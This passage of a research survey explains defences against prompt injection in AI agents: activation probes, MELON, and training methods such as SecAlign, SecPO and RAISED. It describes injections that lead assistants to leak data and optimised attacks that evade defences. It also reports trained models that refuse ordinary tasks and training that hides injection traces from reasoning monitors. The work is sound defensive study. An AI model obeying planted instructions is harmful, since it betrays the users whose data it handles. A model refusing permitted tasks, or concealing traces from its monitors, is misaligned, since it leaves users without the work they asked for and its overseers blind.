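and then convert z into a probability. The training data consists of hidden states with labels, for example some from prompts with an injection and some from clean prompts. Training the probe leaves the assistant's model unchanged, and running it costs almost nothing because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

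Most studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen injected example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC makes probes easy to compare because it does not depend on a threshold, but a company has to choose one, and it cannot tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

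### TaskTracker

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) introduces TaskTracker, which compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. The software first gives the model only the user's request, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out, and records the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. It then does the same with the request followed by the outside text, and subtracts the first activations from the second. A linear probe uses the difference to estimate whether the outside text has added a task.

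The tests covered six open models, from a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion parameters to a Llama-3 model with 70 billion, and used more than 500,000 examples. Each example paired a task with paragraphs of text, some of which contained a second, planted task. Jailbreaks and malicious requests appeared only in the test examples, not in training, but the best linear probe for each model still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99.

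One of their controls tested whether the probe was only reacting to the presence of a question. They put the same questions into paragraphs either as requests to the model or as a natural part of the prose. At the first layer of the smallest Phi-3 model, the probe barely separated the two (0.618). From the middle layers onward, it scored 0.989 or more.

The advantage over text classifiers was less clear. On the main test set, TaskTracker scored 0.996 and Microsoft's Prompt Shields 0.988. On a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, including long documents and synthetic emails, TaskTracker scored 0.934 and Prompt Shields 0.959. Probes, like text classifiers, do best on material that resembles their training data, and TaskTracker overtook Prompt Shields, with 0.989, only after the team retrained it on data similar to the private set.

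*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public contest in which human attackers tried to get past TaskTracker and other defences. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and knew which defence they faced. In the scenario closest to data theft, they had to make a GPT-4o-mini assistant send out a profit forecast from somebody else's email. Of the teams that tried, 60% eventually beat the text classifier, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat a language model acting as judge. When the organisers replayed 25,323 attacks from the first round, TaskTracker caught 76.1% with the Phi-3 model used in the contest and 94.9% with the newer Phi-3.5, against 99.4% for the judge. On attacks from the second round, the best TaskTracker version caught 99.8% and the judge 96.5%.

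### Probes on agents

TaskTracker's main tests used a single request and a single block of text, but agents work over many turns, and an injection may arrive late, in the middle of legitimate tool results. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight open models, from 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion, on AgentDojo with four system prompts and six attacks. The team took the model's hidden state at each turn, just before it began to write. They labelled the state as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model went on to obey it.

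The team trained the probes on 8 combinations of system prompt, setting and attack, and tested them on 16 in which all three were new. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions in the same hidden states. Kimi-K3's probe reached 0.977. The team reported each model's best layer on the test set, so these figures are slightly inflated. An AUROC of 0.977 means that a random clean turn outscores a random injected one about 2% of the time, so this result does not show that the probe could screen a million documents a day.

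High probe scores can also come from shortcuts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to spot malicious banners on web pages shown to a vision-language model, and it scored 0.998. But it scored only 0.489 at telling malicious banners from matching banners full of gibberish, so it may have learned only that a banner was there. Their test used one model and 80 browsing sessions. With small training sets, Dong and colleagues' probe also did much better on its training data than in new settings, though the gap narrowed as they added examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), probes tested on datasets left out of training scored 0.912, which is good but clearly below the headline figures in most papers.

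The agent study tried two attacks meant to be harder to detect, and the probes still scored at least 0.956. In one of them, an automated attacker rewrote each injection until the agent obeyed it, but got no feedback from the probe. This result shows that the probe can detect injections that succeed, but it is little evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

A model often fails to act cautiously even when its hidden states signal an injection. Gupta and Tembey examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

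Dong and colleagues used the probe to narrow this gap, inserting a short passage about injection risk at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On the eight hardest combinations, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%, compared with 82.4% when the passage was inserted at every turn. A false alarm adds only some extra reasoning, so it does much less harm than wrongly blocking a document. For the larger model, a fixed reminder after every tool result did almost as well without a probe, with 0.1% attack success and 89.0% success on ordinary tasks. The probe mattered more for Qwen3-8B, where the reminder left attack success at 18.2%.

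### From reading a role to changing an action

In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues tested whether a signal that a probe finds in the hidden states is also the one the model uses to choose its next action, and whether editing that signal would stop the attack.

They first built 1,440 prompts for each model in which the same command was either an authorised instruction or just material to process. Some commands were in quotation marks, and the strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role from training. Probes still distinguished the roles, with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, so these features cannot explain the result.

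The team then used activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the hidden state from one run of a model into another run and see whether the output changes. They paired requests that needed a weather tool with requests that needed a calculator. They copied only the part of the state that lay along d, the direction from the average state for data to the average state for instructions:

h′ = h + d (d·(h₂ − h)).

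Here h is the original state, h₂ is the state from the other run, and d has length 1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this edit never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying everything except that part changed it in only 4% to 7%. So role could be read at earlier layers than the ones where editing it had much effect. The paired requests needed different tools but had the same role, so the experiment shows that the choice responds to this edit, but not that the model normally makes the choice this way.

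In real attack runs on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, editing along the role direction left the attack success rate near its starting level of 34.6%. The team estimated a different direction by comparing Slack runs where the attack worked with runs where it failed, and editing along that one reduced the rate to 21.2%. Such directions did not carry over well from one source of text to another. One learned from artificial tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks of that type from 85.2% to 15.4% but hardly affected attacks through Slack. The fixed edit did not help against adaptive attacks on Llama, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without it and 27.4% with it. A good probe is therefore useful for raising an alarm, but it is weak evidence that a company could repair the model by editing what the probe found.

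### Presence and control

Most of these probes detect whether the model has read an injection. Detecting whether the injection has taken control of the model's next action is a separate task, and Gupta and Tembey showed in October 2026 that a method can do well at one task and badly at the other. They adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and tested them on the same 2,000 attacks per model. They scored successful and failed attacks separately against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

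PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, detected failed attacks much better than successful ones. Attention Tracker, which did better on successful attacks, uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Its score rises as the model draws less on the user's original instruction.

| AUROC | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
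|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Over all the attacks on Qwen, the two methods scored 0.793 and 0.794, so a comparison that pooled the attacks would have found almost no difference. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace because it conflicts with the task, and that this conflict also makes it easy for the model to reject. A subtler injection leaves a weaker trace and works more often. The study covers only two models and one prompt format. The researchers also added some attacks because they had succeeded, so differences in wording may account for part of the gap.

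Whether a detector is trained on presence or control could make a large difference to a company. Suppose 100 emails with injections reach its assistants, and the model ignores 90 crude ones and obeys 10 subtle ones. A detector trained on presence flags 86 of the crude emails and 4 of the subtle ones, so it catches 90% of the injections but misses six that lead to theft. A detector trained on control flags 9 of the crude emails and 9 of the subtle ones, so it catches 18% of the injections but misses only one that leads to theft.

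A presence detector can also stop a task when the injection would have failed anyway. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B while it classified the sentiment of texts. With the weakest set of instructions, 322 of the attacks failed anyway, but the presence detectors they compared rejected 89% to 100% of those inputs. If a flag stops the whole task, an outsider could block an employee's mail summary with an injection that would not have worked.

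BASIS uses two probes to avoid this. For each of the model's attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, it calculates

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data).

One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present. The other, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will obey. The software rejects an input only if both scores are high. On the same test, it rejected 12.4% of the 322 harmless attacks and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. Training the second probe requires running attacks on the particular model and recording which ones work. The attacks in this test hijacked a text classification, which is very different from hijacking an agent that sends email.

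When text comes in, a company needs to detect whether it contains an injection (presence). Staff want to know about failed attempts too, since the sender may try again, and setting one message aside does little harm. Just before the assistant sends data out or changes something, the company needs to detect whether an injection is influencing the model's actions (control), because an injection that the model ignored is no reason to hold back a legitimate email. Control is hard to judge earlier because it depends on the user's request as well as the document.

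### Running the agent again without the request

An agent's tool calls can also show that an injection has taken control. Normally, the agent's next call depends on the user's request. Once an injection has taken over, the call depends mostly on the planted text, so the agent would probably make the same call if the user had asked for something else. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MELON* on this idea.

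Each time the agent proposes a tool call, MELON runs the model a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the content holds no instructions, the second run normally makes no tool calls. If the second run does make calls, MELON stores them and uses an embedding model to measure how similar they are to the calls in the real run. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs. It keeps the stored calls for later steps because, in the real run, the agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's.

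In the mailbox example, the second run doesn't include the manager's request for a summary. If it still searches for the price list and the real run proposes the same search, the software raises an alarm. If the real run simply writes the summary, nothing matches and the manager gets it, even though one of the emails contained an attack.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Under attack, the agent completed 58.78% of user tasks with MELON and 69.08% without a defence. It completed only 20.83% when a language model screened the tool results for injections, partly because that detector also stopped the agent when an attack would have failed. When there was no attack, MELON reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.41% to 68.04%.

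MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of the harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are correct because nobody had checked the instructions. That is fair for a random web page, but office workers often ask an assistant to follow instructions in a ticket or a colleague's email. MELON cannot distinguish such a request from a hijacking by comparing tool calls.

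MELON also misses attacks that need no tool call. The researchers examined 66 attacks that got through on three models, and in 73% of them the harm was in the agent's written reply, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON would miss a leak through a link or image in the reply for the same reason. Another 15% got through because earlier tool results already contained part of what the attacker wanted. The agent used those results in the real run but fetched that information again in the second run, so the calls did not match.

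The paper's claim that the defence is provable applies only to a version that averages similarity over many second runs, each with a different neutral request. If attacks produce an average similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, then with n runs the chance of a miss is at most exp(−2n × 0.2²), or about 0.03% for 100 runs. This bound assumes that the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. It also assumes an average of 0.7, which an attacker would try to lower. Even the ordinary version roughly doubles the number of model calls.

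### Who can use these methods

A probe needs the model's activations, which in practice means access to its weights. Most companies use a hosted model and receive only its output, so they can't run a probe. The vendor could, and Dong and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already use activation classifiers to catch requests on harmful topics. A company that runs an open model can train its own probe, but would need to retest it after each model update. The TaskTracker team did not check whether a probe trained on one fine-tuned version of a model works on another.

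A small open model can sometimes be probed in place of the hosted one. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the transcripts of agents running on other models, and its probe detected exposure to an injection about as well as each model's own probe. The transcript contains everything needed to detect an injection. It is much harder to learn from a stand-in whether the hosted model will obey the injection, because two models can react differently to the same text.

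MELON doesn't need access to the model's activations, so a company that builds its own agent on a rented model can use it. With a packaged assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vendor controls the software between the model and its tools, so the customer would have to rely on the vendor for this check too.

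## Training models to ignore instructions in untrusted data

Detection adds a check around the assistant's model without changing the model itself. Another approach is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. The main argument for training is that the software already records where each piece of text came from. When a mail search returns forty messages, the software can't tell which of them contain an attack, but it has a record that all forty came from the search and none came from the sales manager. If the model took instructions only from the manager and the developer, and treated everything else as material to work on, it could resist attacks without anyone having to recognise them, including polite requests that no detector would flag.

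Training also needs no extra model calls at run time, and it protects every application a company builds on the model. But a model can give role labels very little weight, as Ye and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b. Most of the work since 2024 has tried to make models give these labels more weight.

### Early ways to mark the boundary

Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text without any training. In one common version, the software adds a statement to the developer's instructions that tool results will appear between two particular symbols and that the model must not follow instructions found there. It then wraps every tool result in those symbols.

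The effect of spotlighting varies widely between models. In tests with fixed attacks on AgentDojo, Dhouib and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, but for Gemma-4-12B the rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. This is likely because the rule about the symbols is itself an instruction, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than the planted one.

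OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, trains the model to follow a similar rule. When two instructions conflict, the developer's outranks the user's, and the user's outranks anything in retrieved content. The model can still follow an instruction in a tool result if it fits what the user asked for. OpenAI deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024, *SecAlign*). That model ran the assistant in the LLMail-Inject contest, where many teams still got it to send out the profit forecast.

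StruQ, a third method from 2024, takes its name from "structured queries" and resembles the parameterised query in databases. Reserved tokens mark where the trusted instruction, the data and the model's response begin. As Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) describe in *May I have your Attention?*, a filter deletes these tokens from any outside text, so an outsider can't forge a boundary. The model still has to learn to respect the boundary, so the StruQ team fine-tuned it on inputs with simulated injections, minimising

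−log p(y | x),

where x is the input including the injection and y is a good answer to the genuine instruction. The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability. Hand-written attacks then almost never worked. But an attack that used the model's own gradients to search for effective wording succeeded more than half the time.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues argued that StruQ's training was incomplete because it showed the model only right answers. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so making a good email summary more likely doesn't necessarily make a response that leaks data much less likely. Leaving out wrong answers hardly matters for an image classifier, which chooses among a few categories, so making the right one more likely makes the others less likely.

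SecAlign uses preference training, which makes a model more likely to give one answer and less likely to give another. Developers usually use this kind of training to teach a model human preferences, so people have to judge each pair of answers. SecAlign needs no human judges because the better answer is always the one that follows the user's instruction instead of the injected one.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) revised the method for larger models and agents in *Meta-SecAlign*, and later work builds on this version. They added a message role called input to the model's usual system and user roles, and the software puts all untrusted text under this new role. They built preference pairs from Cleaned-Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The table shows the steps and applies them to the mailbox example.

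| Part of the pair | How the software makes it | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | Take a request and its data, and plant another example's request in the data | The manager's request for a summary under the user role, and the messages under the input role, one with the outsider's request for the price list |
| Preferred answer, y₊ | Let the original model answer the genuine request with the clean data | A summary of the day's mail |
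| Rejected answer, y₋ | Let the original model answer the planted request alone, as if a user had typed it | A search for the price list |

The original model is easy to attack, but it can still write both answers because it is never given the request and the injection together. The real training examples are much simpler than the mailbox example. In one, the user asks for a recipe, the data is the name of a dish, and the planted request is a question about yoga. Each is a plain request with an answer, and none shows an agent using tools to work through a task.

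Training then minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method from 2023:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes the whole answer y when given x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

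Suppose the original model, reading the injected mailbox, gives the summary a log probability of −60 and the search for the price list −40, so it is more likely to search. At the start of training π equals π₀, so both logarithms in the loss are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Training then moves the summary to −50 and the search to −90. The summary has gained 10 and the search has lost 50, so the bracket is 60, β times the bracket is 6, and the loss is about 0.0025. The model now strongly favours the summary, and this pair has almost no further influence on training.

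In 2024 tests, none of the hand-written attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B trained with SecAlign. The strongest attack with optimised wording succeeded 8% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

### Shortcuts in the training data

The original SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model could do well in training by ignoring the last instruction, without using the role labels. Chen and colleagues found this shortcut in Llama-3.3-70B. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a list of the developer's instructions, and the trained model skipped the request and returned an empty answer. It completed 15.5% of user tasks, compared with 59.8% before training.

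They solved this by varying the position of the planted request, which now comes at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a finished exchange followed by a new request. The share of completed tasks rose to 84.5%, and fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

The source of the answers also mattered. SecAlign had used answers from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and with those the 70B model again completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. Answers from GPT-5 preserved its ability much better but gave worse security. On SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 everyday requests with an extra instruction planted in the data, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time after training on GPT-5's answers and 4.0% after training on the model's own. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that when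 the answers are in another model's style, part of the training teaches style. With both changes, the model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of ordinary ability.

These figures come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested an optimised gradient-based attack and found Meta-SecAlign more robust than SecAlign, but later attacks of other types succeeded almost every time.

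### Training on attacks that work

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) attributes Meta-SecAlign's failure to weak training attacks and a loss that ties the model to an insecure reference model.

The second problem comes from the DPO loss. Under certain conditions, minimising it is equivalent to maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty protects the model's general ability. But every input in this training contains an injection, and the reference is the undefended model reading that same injection, so the penalty pulls the model towards the behaviour that the training is meant to remove.

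A better reference would be an ideal model with two properties:

- On a clean input, it behaves exactly like the undefended model.
- On an input with an injection, it behaves as if the injection were absent.

No such model exists, but one with these properties would give each answer to an injected input the same probability that the undefended model gives it for the clean version. The trainer has the clean version of every example because the software made the injected version from it. SecPO therefore keeps the DPO formula and changes only the reference terms, from π₀(y | x) to π₀(y | x_clean).

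In the mailbox example, suppose that without the outsider's passage the original model gives the summary a log probability of −30 and the search for the price list −200, since nobody asked for the search. At the start of training, the bracket in the formula is (−60 + 30) − (−40 + 200) = −190, and the loss is about 19. When DPO's loss has fallen to 0.0025, SecPO's is still about 13, so training on this pair still pushes the model away from the search at almost full strength. The two losses behave nearly alike for an injection that did not work on the original model, so SecPO concentrates training on the injections that did. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reduced the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

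Chen and colleagues also prove that SecPO is equivalent to training towards the ideal model, but the proof assumes that the preferences follow a particular statistical model. They acknowledge that their fixed pairs may not follow it, so the experiments support SecPO more strongly than the theorem does.

The other change is adversarial training. For each example, an attacker model writes eight injections, the model in training answers them, and a judge model scores how far each answer complied with the injected request. The attacker uses the scores to write eight more, for 30 rounds in total. The trainer uses the most successful of the 240 injections and repeats the search for the next batch against the updated model.

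The search took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues rejected two alternatives because they required too much computing power. Gradient search takes about a minute of chip time per example, and training an attacker model alongside the defender is a method for large laboratories, such as OpenAI with its self-play. To protect a bigger model, they reused the 19,157 examples with their optimised injections to train Qwen3.6-27B. This training took seven hours on eight chips and required no new search.

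The tests used optimised attacks that were not used in training. One, a genetic search, keeps a population of injections and uses a language model to write variations on the best, up to 800 per case. Another, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, then makes ten attempts per case. DTaP is a benchmark of agent tasks in many settings, such as finance and customer service. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B.

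| Test | Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | Fixed, six versions | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP | PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo | Fixed | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, 80 cases | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP | Fixed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

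The Meta-SecAlign column shows that a fixed test can reveal little about a model's resistance to other attacks. On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the genetic search succeeded against it almost as often as against the undefended model.

SecPO did far better, without a clear loss of ability. Its model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original model, and averaged 89.1% on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, compared with 88.9%. The same genetic search succeeded in 11.3% of cases against GPT-5.5, a much larger model with its own defences. An earlier search of the same type succeeded in 99% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting.

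The 8.8% figure is seven successes in 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%, so SecPO's apparent lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. On SEP, Chen and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule than the benchmark's own, which looks for a particular word in the answer. They counted an attack as successful only if all nine judgements by three language models agreed. When they checked 1,024 answers by hand, the nine-vote rule had made no mistakes, while the word rule had wrongly counted 67 successes.

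Both changes lowered the attack success rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search on SEP succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after the team added the stronger attacks, and 13.3% after they also replaced the loss.

Attacks that still worked tended to present the unauthorised action as a step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for. One planted note in a software project said that the tests would pass only if the agent added a certain piece of code, and the agent added it while making the repair the user wanted. A comparable office attack would be an email saying that a customer's order can't go ahead until the assistant forwards a document.

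### Judging an answer token by token

A hijacked assistant often follows both the user's request and the injected instruction, for example by summarising an email and then searching for a price list. Preference training handles such an answer badly because it matches neither the preferred answer nor the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with a judge doesn't help much either, because a single bad score for the whole answer also penalises the good summary.

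*SecOPD* (August 2026) gives feedback on each token instead. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) let the model in training write an answer z to the input with the injection. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean input and scores the same answer. The feedback on token number t is

A_t = log π₀(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(z_t | injected input, earlier tokens).

Positive feedback makes a token more likely in future, and negative feedback makes it less likely. In the mailbox example, the words of the summary are about equally likely with or without the injection, so their feedback is close to zero. Suppose the token that begins the search has a probability of 0.6 for the model reading the injection and 0.001 for the frozen copy, which never sees it. The token's feedback is log(0.001/0.6), or about −6.4. Training therefore makes the search less likely and barely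 changes the summary. The frozen copy doesn't need to resist injections because its input never contains one.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B this way, on roughly the same simple examples as Meta-SecAlign. PISmith succeeded against their model on 9.0% of SEP cases, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign and 61.2% for a version trained by reinforcement learning with a judge. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the undefended model. Average scores on seven tests of ordinary ability stayed at 88.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered them to 83.1%.

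Results in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace were worse than the benchmark average. There, 24.8% of the fixed attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed only 50.5% of user tasks under attack, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model. SecOPD also did worse when Chen, Peng and colleagues retested it in October. The genetic search succeeded against it on 86.7% of SEP cases, and fixed attacks on DTaP succeeded 48.4% of the time, nearly as often as against the undefended model (52.4%).

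Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained with SecOPD's method on their own optimised injections. The genetic search then succeeded 34.4% of the time and the DTaP attacks 15.5%. Feedback on each token is probably an improvement, but it can't make up for weak attacks in the training data.

A result against a single optimised attack is therefore only modest evidence, and the evidence for SecPO is also modest, although it was tested against three. Independent tests would also help, because one group produced most of the evidence for this approach. Sizhe Chen co-wrote StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote SecPO, also worked on the genetic attack used to test it.

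### Agents that must act on what they read

All these methods teach the model to ignore instructions in outside text, but an agent often needs to act on a tool result, such as an error message containing the correct file name. If every training example penalises following a tool result, the model can learn to stop in these cases and hand the task back to the user. Dhouib and colleagues found this behaviour in models trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, and designed RAISED to avoid it.

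RAISED first has the model write its own training data. A frozen copy of the model generates a small working environment with a set of records, three to six tools written as Python functions, a user's request and a program that checks for success. Many of the tasks require acting on something a tool returns. A separate run of the same model attempts the task, and the software keeps the attempt only if it passes the checks. Another run then writes injections and places them in the tool results, without access to the user's request. Dhouib and colleagues collected 10,000 of these examples for each model.

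Training uses the original model as the teacher. At each token i, the software stores q_i, the teacher's probabilities for the next token when it reads the clean record. The model in training, the student, reads either the clean record or the version with injections, with equal chance, and training minimises

the sum over i of KL(q_i ‖ p_i),

where p_i is the student's distribution for the next token and KL is a measure of how far two distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. The clean records keep the student close to its original behaviour. The injected ones train it to behave as if the injection were absent and still use the rest of the tool result. SecOPD compares only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote, whereas RAISED compares nearly the whole distribution, along a solution that the software has already checked.

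Dhouib and colleagues tested three open models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks depend more on information the model finds while doing them. For comparison, the table uses their Meta-SecAlign results, which come from a shorter training run than the original.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success: none / Meta-SecAlign / RAISED | Tasks completed without attack: none / Meta-SecAlign / RAISED |
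|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5% / 1.1% / 1.0% | 84.5% / 77.3% / 83.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 61.7% / 45.6% / 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 11.7% / 4.0% / 0.5% | 48.5% / 50.2% / 50.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 17.6% / 7.8% / 1.9% | 25.0% / 22.2% / 25.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8% / 1.9% / 0.9% | 88.7% / 88.7% / 87.3% |

Both kinds of training stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma, but the agent completed more of its tasks after RAISED. Much of that benefit comes from the training tasks. When the team generated tasks without steering them towards cases where the agent must act on a tool result, the share of AgentDojo tasks Gemma completed fell from 83.5% to 80.8%.

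Across 88 AgentDojo cases, injections changed the original Gemma's hidden states by 0.45 of their normal size at the layer where the change was greatest. After RAISED training, the figure was 0.23. In a related check on 72 cases, the original model began the attacker's tool call 62.5% of the time and the trained model 12.5%.

The attacks in these tests were all fixed, meaning they did not adapt to the model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, which learns from its successful attacks, but against most models it never had a first success. They rightly do not count this as evidence of robustness. Fixed attacks succeeded just as rarely against Meta-SecAlign before optimised attacks broke it, so RAISED's resistance to a determined attacker is unknown.

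### What the training takes for granted

These methods all assume that the software puts each piece of text under the correct role. This is easy for mail search results but harder for other text. Some DTaP attacks hide in tool descriptions, and in the SecPO tests the added text reached the model under the input role. OpenAI's layout for gpt-oss puts tool descriptions under the developer role, which ranks above the user. An assistant that follows this layout and loads a tool from an outside supplier would give any attacker's text in its description a trusted label, and the training would then help the attacker.

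The input role also treats all outside text alike, including emails from strangers and colleagues, though the manager may well want the assistant to do what a colleague asks. Chen and colleagues say that SecPO pursues the simplest of three goals, which is to ignore injected text altogether. A harder goal is to process such text as data when the task requires it, for example when someone asks for a translation of a suspicious email. The hardest is to follow an outside instruction only when the user's request authorises it, which they regard as an open problem. RAISED makes some progress towards this goal, but its training covers only the kinds of guidance in its generated tasks.

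A model that learns to answer as if the injection were absent also doesn't report it, so the manager would get a clean summary with no warning that somebody had tried to steal the price list. Peng and colleagues point out a related problem for monitoring. SecOPD trains the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of an injection would find none. A company using such a model would still want a separate detector for its logs.

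The largest gap in the tests is their coverage of reasoning models. Chen and colleagues turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B when training and evaluating SecPO, and left reasoning models to future work. Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with reasoning on, but only against fixed attacks. Both teams turned reasoning off when they ran optimised attacks on SecOPD. Many current assistants reason at length before they act, and a planted request could influence that reasoning before it influences a tool call.

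## Training against automated attackers at the large laboratories

In SecPO's training, an ordinary language model rewrote each injection until it worked. The large laboratories have the resources to train the attacker as well. They argue that a model learns to resist only the kinds of attack it is trained on, so a stronger attacker should produce a more resistant model. Human testers write good attacks but too few of them, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that a model quickly overfits to the patterns in a small collection of attacks. A trained attacker can write as many attacks as the training needs, and it can improve as the model does.

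### First attempts at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind described an early version of this approach in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Automated attackers repeatedly rewrote an injection based on Gemini's responses. In the main test, the injection was meant to make an assistant send out private details from the user's earlier conversation. Google then fine-tuned Gemini on successful attacks. This made Gemini 2.5 harder to attack than Gemini 2.0, but attackers who kept adapting still succeeded, and the team recommended further defences around the model.

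Wallace and colleagues count Google's work among earlier efforts that used narrow goals and few environments. The genetic search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro almost every time, which partly supports their view.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is a training set for the instruction hierarchy. Each example is a conversation with a rule in a high-ranking message and an empty slot in a lower-ranking one, which an attacker fills with text meant to make the model break the rule. OpenAI later expanded the set with rules that code can check, such as never revealing a PIN. Even so, attackers learned to exploit unclear rules, so some measured successes reflect faults in the test. When one rule forbade pictograms, for example, an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the code would have counted as a violation.

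These examples are mostly direct injections. For indirect ones, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. The mailbox example can illustrate the seven steps in each round.

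1. The software picks a task and a defender model. Here the task is the sales manager's request for a summary of the day's mail.
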